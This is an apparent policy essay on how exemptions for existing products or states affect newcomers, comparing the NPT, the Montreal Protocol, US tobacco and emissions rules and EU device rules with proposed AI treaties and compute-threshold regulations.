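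India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. Its governments have objected ever since that the treaty lets some states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to others, which Indian officials have called "nuclear apartheid". India also had security reasons for refusing. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, China tested a bomb two years later, and India failed to get a security guarantee it considered adequate from the nuclear powers. India exploded its own device in 1974, seven years too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so it could join only by disarming.

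The later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how hard it is to satisfy this kind of objection. It exempts no member from its ban on nuclear test explosions, yet India rejected it too, partly because it set no deadline for disarmament and left the nuclear powers with their weapons and the knowledge from past tests. India also cited its own security, and it tested again in 1998. A ban on new activity can apply equally to everyone and still favour those who have already finished. A cap on AI training that leaves old models alone has the same problem.

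An exemption was evidently not enough to bring France and China into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both had the favourable terms and still stayed out until 1992. China denounced the treaty as a way for the two superpowers to preserve their monopoly, while France said it would behave as if it had joined.

A 1963 forecast allows a rough comparison among states with the same disadvantage. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud describes a US Defense Department study that predicted eight more countries would acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China did so before the treaty's cut-off. India, Israel and South Africa built weapons outside the treaty. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany joined it and never built any.

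All seven later states faced the same unequal terms, so those terms alone can't explain why they chose differently. Japan, Australia and West Germany had American protection, which India, Israel and South Africa lacked. Sweden had no formal alliance, so protection isn't the whole explanation either. Robichaud also credits export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against acquiring the bomb.

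Some holdouts joined later, after their security situations and domestic politics had changed, even though the treaty still divided its members by the same cutoff date. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its weapons, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

About 190 states have joined, and only five are exempt. Unequal terms may do more damage than that record suggests, because most members had little prospect of building a bomb. In the earlier example, a state with no chance of coming out ahead would value staying out at 0.4, so it would accept the frozen deal worth 0.6. The decisions of the few states with a realistic chance of building the weapon are a better guide to what capable AI states would do.

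India's case also shows that the penalty for staying out can shrink. After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. In 2008, the group agreed to let members sell India civilian nuclear technology, although India still hadn't joined the treaty. A large state may reasonably expect the terms for outsiders to improve if it waits.

The unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably contributed to India's refusal to sign it, but nobody can show that India would have accepted equal ones. The United States and the Soviet Union would not have signed a fully equal treaty, because it would have required them to give up their nuclear weapons.

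### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that refrigerators once used. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it gave later entrants extra time to comply. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the restricted chemicals a head each year could delay the limits by ten years.

The protocol also had a grandfathering element. It initially required industrial countries to halve their CFC use from its 1986 level by 1998, so the countries that had used the most kept the largest allowances. China and India, which used little and expected to need many more refrigerators, stayed out. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should help pay for substitutes.

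In June 1990, the members agreed to create a fund for developing countries. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Both had been eligible for the extra time since 1987, but that alone had not persuaded them to join. The money probably helped.

Trade restrictions may have helped too. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing suppliers and customers. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made joining cheaper. All of this happened within a few years, so the dates can't show how much the fund alone contributed.

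The Vienna Convention, the agreement behind the protocol, now has 198 members, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). But an AI treaty would probably have to offer a lagging state more than the protocol did. Refrigerators still work with a different coolant, whereas a state that gives up training advanced models has no comparable substitute unless other states share their models.

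### Companies and the US tobacco law

A state can decline to join a treaty, but a company subject to a law can only comply, leave the market or sell illegally. American tobacco regulation offers evidence about this choice because it combines a permanent exemption with a demanding review for newcomers.

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 lets tobacco products that were on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007 stay on the market without authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A later product generally needs that authorisation, even if it is less harmful. Its maker must show either that selling it is appropriate for protecting public health or that it is substantially equivalent to an older product.

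The FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016, but the cut-off date remained early 2007. Very few e-cigarettes were on sale then, so almost the whole industry consisted of later entrants. Companies submitted applications for more than 26 million products, counting each flavour and strength separately. By mid-2025, the FDA had authorised 39, all from Juul and three brands owned by large tobacco groups.

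Many other sellers ignored the requirement. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the number of different e-cigarette devices on sale had nearly tripled since 2020, to more than 9,000, mainly because of unauthorised disposable products from China. British American Tobacco estimated in 2025 that unauthorised products made up about 70% of the American market. The company has an interest in a high figure because it sells an authorised brand and wants stricter enforcement, but illegal sales were clearly widespread.

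The exemption for old cigarettes probably isn't the main reason e-cigarettes are sold illegally. Under a uniform rule, an e-cigarette maker would still face a costly application and a high risk of refusal. Illegal sellers can also offer sweet and fruity flavours, which the FDA had not authorised for any e-cigarette by mid-2025. Many manufacturers are abroad, where American regulators have little power over them, and enforcement has been weak.

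Suppose an application costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of an approval worth $30 million. Applying loses $2 million on average. Selling illegally earns $4 million but carries a 20% chance of a $1 million fine, so it gains $3.8 million on average. If the law also required old cigarettes to pass review, competition might weaken enough to double the value of approval to $60 million. Applying would then gain $1 million on average, but selling illegally would still earn much more.

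Now suppose illegal sellers also face a 50% chance of an $8 million fine, so that illegal selling earns nothing on average. The company then leaves the market if cigarettes are exempt and applies if they are not. Unequal terms can therefore determine whether a newcomer complies, but only when breaking the law is no longer its best option.

Frontier developers are fewer and easier to find than sellers of disposable e-cigarettes. The closest AI equivalent of those sellers would be a foreign company that published a downloadable model without following the rules in the countries where people used it.

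### What AI treaty drafts let leaders keep

The most detailed AI proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty with commentary on each article. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

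Existing models could stay in use, whatever their size. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models were above the threshold in mid-2025. An owner could also train an existing model further, using up to 10^23 FLOP. This limit works somewhat like a modification trigger, but exceeding it would break the treaty rather than bring the model under stricter rules.

Scher and colleagues say the draft spares models that developers have already published because nobody can stop people from using the copies. That reason doesn't apply to models that run only on their developers' own computers, but the draft spares those too, to preserve the benefits of services such as ChatGPT.

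If the leader has a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, it keeps a model built with 1,000 times the compute allowed to newcomers, who are capped at 10^24 FLOP. Better algorithms would normally close this gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, and at that rate a newcomer could match the leader's model after a little over six years. But the draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such progress would defeat the cap, and the gap would remain if that restriction worked.

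Old frontier models matter little today mainly because better ones soon replace them, and a training ban would also stop that. Under the treaty, nobody could train a larger replacement, and Scher and colleagues say the halt might last for decades. The last models finished before the cut-off could remain the best in the world throughout, which would strengthen the rush to qualify.

Published models would reduce the disadvantage. A newcomer could download one trained above the line, use it and train it further within the limit. Its disadvantage would then be the gap between the best private model and the best published one, which could be much smaller than a factor of 1,000. The newcomer might also pay for access to a private model, though the owner or its government could later cut it off.

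Two precedents that Scher and colleagues cite treated existing assets more strictly than their draft does. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than 4,000 warheads. A similar AI treaty would require developers to withdraw their largest models, which would help lagging states but give the leaders less reason to sign.

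The naval treaty required countries to scrap ships, but it still let Japan keep only three tons of large warships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. Japan signed, later demanded equality, and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. Japan was also expanding in China by then, so the ratio was not its only motive. Still, a state can accept unequal terms when it is weaker and reject them after it grows stronger.

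*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found other proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, although some would trigger regulation instead of a ban. If finished models are exempt, a lower cap on new ones leaves newcomers further behind. Some of the proposals would let a joint international laboratory train models above the threshold, so that states could share in the most advanced work without each building its own.

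### Who would vote, and what outsiders would lose

A lagging state might accept a temporary disadvantage more readily if it could help decide when that disadvantage ends. The institute's proposal has two versions that differ sharply on this. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence.

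| | Earlier website version | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 seats: five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected | The United States and China at first, with room to add others |
| How it decides | Usually by majority | By consensus, so either state can block a decision |
| Amending the treaty | Every member must accept, or none may object within 90 days if the council recommends the change | The council alone decides, by consensus |
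| Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved after 30 days if the agency doesn't respond or extend the review | Require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |

Under the later version, India could suggest an amendment but could not vote on it. An Indian company would need approval from both American and Chinese officials to train even a medium-sized model. China is also behind the United States, by about seven months according to an estimate Finke cites, but it would have a veto. The two leading states would therefore have roughly equal say, and everyone else would have less.

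Scher and colleagues defend the small council as reflecting who leads in AI, and they argue that fewer decision-makers would let the treaty adapt faster. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, takes a middle course. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election.

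Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would also need permission to sell these countries other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the processors in phones. Outsiders could still rent computing power or use AI models over the internet, though Scher and colleagues say members could ban that too.

The draft makes joining more attractive largely by making it worse to stay out. If there were credible evidence that a state that hadn't joined was trying to develop superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

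Scher and colleagues argue that once the United States and China lead a coalition, nearly every other state will join, partly because governments will by then understand the danger better. Members could also keep their chips under supervision and might gain security and access to computing infrastructure. States that still refused would face sanctions.

The earlier example supports part of this reply. If the lagging state came to see a 40% risk of disaster instead of 20%, it would accept frozen terms without payment. If it still saw a 20% risk, sanctions that cut the value of staying out by more than 0.1 would also bring it in. But after signing, a state that joined to escape sanctions has a reason to cheat if it thinks inspectors won't notice, whereas one that fears disaster has its own reason to obey.

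Sanctions may also fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. They think an AI deal between only the United States and China would hold off the next closest competitor for perhaps a couple of years, so a capable holdout could seriously damage the agreement.

### Leaving the agreement

States may be more willing to accept poor terms if they can leave. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would have no end date. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face sanctions or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

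These conditions would discourage a state from joining to build up a chip industry and then withdrawing. They would also make the original bargain harder to leave, so a state that expected to catch up might demand better terms before signing.

Finke proposes a looser arrangement. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave on four months' notice.

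The notice period is short because of holdouts. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, but that a weaker state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider caught up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. One capable holdout can therefore make an agreement less durable even for the states that joined.

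### Whether AI is enough like nuclear weapons

The threat to withhold chips works only if outsiders can't get them elsewhere. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can restrict. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) think AI has no equivalent, because smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, competitors may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

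Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They think this holds at least until someone builds superintelligence, which could give its creator a lasting advantage. Exclusion from an AI treaty would therefore hurt a state less, because it could still do a great deal with slightly older chips and published models. But a state inside the treaty would also lose less by staying behind the leader than a state without nuclear weapons does, so it might accept unequal terms for a smaller payment.

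In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks chips give suppliers more control than nuclear materials do. Each restricted nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many of the steps in making advanced AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a state that loses its supply soon falls behind. Both arguments have weakened somewhat as Chinese companies have built up their own chip production. A ban on larger training runs would also make owning the newest chips less important.

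Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let any state buy the most advanced chips if it met common safety standards. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the proposal has no cut-off date, so a state that failed to qualify one year could qualify the next. Belfield accepts that critics might still object, as they do to the nuclear treaty, that it unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He suggests that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their purchases and that China might regard the scheme as hostile, but these are his predictions, not those governments' stated positions.

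China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative takes the general position that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. India has called for developing countries to have wider access to AI, including at the 2025 Paris summit, which its prime minister co-chaired.

Both statements came before the draft by Scher and colleagues, so neither is a response to it. China was mainly objecting to American limits on chip sales, and the draft would give it legal access to chips and a veto. India would get the chips but no vote, which is closer to the position it rejected in 1968.

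## Which designs keep an exemption from lasting

Lawmakers can put an end date on an exemption, narrow it, reduce what owners gain by keeping an old plant or model in use, or reduce what newcomers have to pay. End dates are the simplest remedy, but legislators tend to postpone them when many companies aren't ready.

### Whether end dates hold

The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017 but let manufacturers keep selling devices certified under the old rules until 26 May 2024. In March 2023, it moved that deadline to the end of 2027 for most high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)10* (2023) lists the reasons: the organisations that certify devices couldn't process all of the devices in time, many smaller manufacturers weren't prepared, and health workers were warning of shortages. The EU also dropped a rule that would have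 stopped sales of leftover stock a year after the grace period.

The EU extended the grace period for diagnostic tests in 2022 and again in 2024. It now ends between 2027 and 2029, depending on the test's risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*, the extensions reduced the risk of shortages but couldn't fix the underlying problems. In December 2025, the Commission proposed changing the rules themselves, after an evaluation found that they had caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices (Amand-Eeckhout (2026)).

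Legislators have already postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules once for similar reasons. The bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission wanted to link the new start date to readiness, but legislators chose fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they don't speed up the standards. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels only gave itself more time.

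The prospect of an extension can discourage companies from preparing. Suppose a manufacturer that waits saves €300,000 if legislators extend the deadline but loses €900,000 in sales if they don't. Waiting pays if the chance of an extension is above 75%. That chance rises as more manufacturers wait, because legislators don't want hospitals to run short.

The 2023 extension reduced this reward by covering only safe devices whose manufacturers had taken steps towards compliance. An AI law could likewise give extra time only to companies that had applied for a test by a set date.

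### Triggers that allow safety fixes

A modification trigger does less harm if owners know which changes they can make without losing the exemption. The EU's device rules end the grace period for an older device if its design or intended purpose changes significantly, much like the AI Act's trigger for high-risk systems. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national representatives, classifies common changes as significant or not in its *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023). The last column of the table suggests how the same approach might apply to a hiring tool.

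| Change to an older medical device | Ends the grace period? | Comparable change to a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix that restores the original specification | No | Correcting a scoring error |
| Security update | No | Closing a gap that exposes applicants' records |
| Corrective action that a national authority has accepted | No | Retraining the tool to remove confirmed bias |
| Narrower intended purpose | No | No longer using the tool for senior jobs |
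| New medical function that may change a diagnosis or treatment | Yes | Analysing video interviews |
| Software that replaces a required user input with automatic control | Yes | Rejecting applicants without a recruiter's approval |

Bug fixes and security updates count as minor only if they don't worsen the device's balance of risks and benefits. The manufacturer must document its reasoning, and the organisation that certified the device can confirm in writing that the change is allowed.

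Written confirmation from a regulator would help the hiring-tool vendor in the earlier example, which skipped a patch worth €50,000 because it had a 10% chance of triggering €1 million in compliance costs. If the vendor could pay €5,000 for confirmation that the patch wouldn't trigger those costs, it would gain €45,000 by making the patch.

The guidance isn't legally binding, and it still discourages some improvements. A change to an algorithm that may alter a diagnosis can end the grace period, even if the new diagnosis is more accurate. For devices, this problem should disappear when the grace period ends. The AI Act's exemption for private customers has no end date, so the same trigger could discourage improvements for as long as the old tool remains profitable.

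A regulator could let a frontier model keep its exemption after patches that only make it refuse more harmful requests, and run the same capability tests before and after other changes. If the model's success rate on hacking tasks rose from 40% to 55%, for example, the exemption would end, even if the developer had used very little extra training.

### Free allowances that survive a plant's closure

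The US sulphur-dioxide market gave incumbents free emission allowances without rewarding them for keeping old plants open. From 1995, a power plant needed an allowance for each ton it emitted. The government based each existing plant's free allowances on the fuel it had burned between 1985 and 1987, scaled to fit a national cap. Owners could sell any allowances they didn't use.

Only plants operating in those years received free allowances, but their owners kept receiving them after the plants closed. Bialek and colleagues infer from this design that the free allocation probably didn't affect decisions to run or retire boilers.

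Suppose an old plant earns $1.5 million a year before allowance costs, emits 10,000 tons and receives 10,000 free allowances worth $200 each. Running it uses up allowances the owner could sell for $2 million.

| Rule | Owner's yearly gain if the plant runs | Owner's yearly gain if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps the allowances after closure | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Owner loses the allowances on closure | $1.5 million | $0 |
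| Ordinary exemption, with no allowances | $1.5 million | $0 |

The owner closes the plant only if it can keep the free allowances afterward. If closure ended them, the owner would keep the plant running, just as it would under an ordinary exemption.

A new plant that emitted 1,000 tons would have to buy allowances for $200,000. Running the old plant means its owner gives up $2 million in allowance sales, so the cleaner plant has a cost advantage. But only the old plant's owner received free allowances, which matters if the newcomer struggles to raise money.

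This incentive depends on a strict cap. Under a later programme with generous limits, allowances sold for $1 to $5. At $5, the old plant's allowances would be worth only $50,000 a year, so the owner would keep running the plant. The market also didn't replace New Source Review, so new coal plants still had to meet stricter standards than exempt ones.

An AI version could use the cap on total training compute discussed earlier. Incumbents would receive free shares based on past use, while newcomers would have to buy theirs. The regulator couldn't give every newcomer a free share without exceeding the cap or shrinking the other shares, and companies could create subsidiaries to collect extra free shares. The regulator could auction part of the total to newcomers, but they would still have to pay for their shares.

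An old power plant uses up emissions allowances every year it runs, which gives its owner a reason to retire it. Allowances for training compute wouldn't give an AI developer the same reason to retire a finished model, because the model needs no more training compute. To create that incentive, the regulator would also have to ration the compute used to run models, which would affect every customer.

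Trading also works better for pollution than for AI because the harm from each ton of pollution roughly adds up. One model trained with 10^27 FLOP could be dangerous in ways that ten models trained with 10^26 FLOP are not. Stavins expects local air-quality limits to remain alongside a trading system so that pollution doesn't concentrate in one place. An AI market would likewise need safety tests for individual models. It would have far fewer participants than the sulphur market, so a leading developer might refuse to sell allowances to a rival. Requiring sales through a central auction would make such a refusal harder.

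### Rules that cover old and new alike

An exemption from one rule is worth less if other rules still apply. Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption from New Source Review had a weaker effect in states with strict sulphur rules of their own. New boilers usually met those rules already because they had scrubbers, while the owners of exempt boilers might have to buy cleaner coal or new equipment.

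Suppose federal law makes the owner of a new plant spend $100 million on controls but exempts an old plant, giving the old plant a $100 million advantage. If a state rule makes the old plant's owner spend $70 million and costs the new plant nothing extra, the advantage falls to $30 million. The evidence comes from comparing states that may differ in other ways, but the explanation is plausible because state rules directly raised the cost of running exempt plants.

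During the grace period in the EU's medical device rules, manufacturers of older devices must already follow the new requirements on registration, safety monitoring and incident reporting. An AI law could likewise apply incident reporting and security duties right away, while giving developers longer to meet duties that might require retraining. But if the duties that apply right away were strict enough to remove most of the exemption's advantage, they would also impose most of the cost it was meant to avoid.

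### Paying owners to retire old units

A payment for scrapping old equipment can offset the incentive to keep it. According to Stavins, an owner scraps a broken car when the repair would cost more than the difference between the car's working value and its scrap value. If a car would be worth $900 repaired and $100 as scrap, a $700 repair is worthwhile because it adds $800 in value. A $250 payment raises the scrap value to $350, so the same repair adds only $550 and the owner scraps the car.

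Gruenspecht simulated paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars, alongside the American emission limits. Stavins reports that this combination was better for the environment than either the limits alone or no new limits. A real programme would also pay some owners who were about to scrap their cars anyway.

That would be a serious problem for frontier models, because developers already retire most of them within two or three years. Payments would make more sense for old hiring tools, because they could cover an employer's cost of moving records and retraining staff. They wouldn't work for models with published weights, because nobody could confirm that every copy had been deleted.

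### Rules for companies instead of models

Regulating companies rather than individual models could make a model's age matter much less. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. A covered company would regularly disclose dangerous capabilities it had found in any model it was training, storing or deploying.

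Under this kind of rule, a developer would gain nothing by calling a new model an update to an old one. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the boundary between old and new models would have no legal significance. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and US law often regulates the institution, whereas drug law regulates individual products, which change slowly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, like Caputo, argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's capability, because models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, perform better when given more computing time per question.

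In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-based thresholds, arguing that the special risks come from the models themselves and that developers vary considerably. They also note that, with the same computing time per question, a model trained with more compute tends to perform better.

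Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models from smaller companies. They worry less that large companies will split up to stay below the spending threshold, because courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one.

A spending test could also release an incumbent too early. If a developer spent $1.2 billion in 2027 and $800 million in 2028, and planned to spend less in 2029, it would fall outside the example rule in 2029 while still selling its old models. Lawmakers could prevent this by covering a company as long as it offered any model it had trained while above the spending threshold. A spending test with that threshold would do little about the AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems, because few hiring-tool vendors spend close to $1 billion.

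### Thresholds that change on a schedule

Regularly reviewing a threshold can free old models from a rule without giving them an advantage over new ones. Suppose regulators find that models trained with less than 10^27 FLOP no longer pose much risk and raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27. The rule would stop covering an incumbent's old model and a newcomer's new one at the same time if each was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

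Arnold and Bernardo think a process for updating the rules is perhaps the most important part of an AI policy, and they warn that legislators tend to leave it out. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have adjusted its thresholds only for inflation. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at predictable intervals by an agency with enough expertise, and a clause stating the law's purpose so that the agency can't extend it to ordinary chatbots. Each review would still give companies a chance to lobby for a threshold that suited them.

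They also suggest exemptions based on evidence instead of age. A model might be exempt from some duties if it had fallen out of use, or if it had been available for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. This would be fairer to newcomers, who could earn the same exemptions. But a few safe months are weak evidence about rare catastrophes, so such exemptions are better suited to common harms.

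### Helping entrants and late-joining states

Governments can reduce a newcomer's costs without exempting its model from safety tests. If testing costs $5 million and the government pays 80% of that for a company's first model, the newcomer pays $1 million. Subsidizing ten such companies a year would cost taxpayers $40 million. Subsidizing every model would cost more and mostly help incumbents, which release more models.

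The EU expects each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027. In these sandboxes, companies can develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. They could help newcomers learn what regulators want, but it is too early to tell from them whether such support increases competition at the frontier.

The equivalent for states that join an AI treaty late would be a share of the benefits. Members could offer them money, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did, or computing time, or access to the models that leading states kept. In the earlier example, the lagging state would join for benefits worth slightly more than 0.1.

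The offer should not grow just because a state refuses to join. If members offered a share of 0.11 this year and 0.3 next year, the state would have reason to wait. Members could avoid this by publishing the terms in advance and basing each state's share on its income or population. A poor state that developed an AI industry later would then qualify on the same terms as one that had joined at the start.

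Model access would be a weak incentive if the leader could withdraw it after a dispute. Putting some computing capacity under joint control would make the promise of access more credible, but it would require the leader to give up more and could spread capabilities that the treaty was meant to contain.

### A testing rule with a 12-month grace period

Suppose a law takes effect on 1 January 2028 that requires developers to have new models tested before release. Models already on the market can stay there untested until 1 January 2029. A test costs $5 million and takes three months. Safety patches don't end the grace period, but changes that make a model substantially more capable do.

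*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on aircraft certification, would have a regulator authorise training, set safety requirements during it, check the test results before release and impose continuing duties afterwards. A developer can't seek permission for training it has already finished, so a compliance deadline for old models can cover only the steps after training.

An incumbent would probably release any nearly finished model before the law took effect. If the model earned $100 million a month, releasing it in late December 2027 instead of early January would avoid a three-month wait and bring in $300 million sooner. That is far more than the test would cost, and gives the developer a reason to cut its own safety checks short. The developer could safely patch the model after release and, since some frontier models stay on sale for only about a year, might retire it before the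 deadline without ever having it tested.

An entrant whose first model was ready in January would have to wait until April. At $30 million a month, the figure from the earlier licensing example, the delay would cost $90 million, compared with $5 million for the test itself. Cutting the test from three months to one would therefore save the entrant $60 million, far more than a subsidy covering the whole test. The entrant might also build its product on a downloadable model released before the cut-off, as long as its changes didn't make the model much more capable.

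An open-weight developer, which publishes its models' weights, would have the same reason to release early, but the effects would last longer. If its model failed a test in late 2028, the developer could remove the download page but not the copies others had made. It could publish a safer version, but people could keep using the old one, so the 12-month grace period would in practice be permanent for those copies.

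The deadline could also fail if there were too few evaluators. Suppose 60 older models needed tests and evaluators could complete 40 tests in a year. If half of those tests went to new models, evaluators would test only 20 of the older ones. Legislators would then have to remove up to 40 models from the market or extend the deadline, as the EU did for medical devices.

Lawmakers could reduce each of these problems, at a cost.

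| Problem | Possible remedy | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rush to release models before the law starts | Set the cut-off at the date the bill is introduced | Developers may pay for tests under a bill that never passes |
| Incumbents retire old models without testing them | Shorten the grace period to six months | Evaluators must test more models at once |
| Developers make old models more capable without retraining | Test the whole system, including how long it can work on a question | More frequent tests and disputes over what counts as a substantial gain |
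| Entrants earn nothing while they wait | Test each company's first model before others | Incumbents' new models wait longer |
| Published models stay in use after failing | Require large hosting companies to remove them | Copies on private computers remain |
| Evaluators can't finish in time | Test the riskiest models first, and extend the deadline only for developers that applied early | Some older models stay on sale untested for longer |
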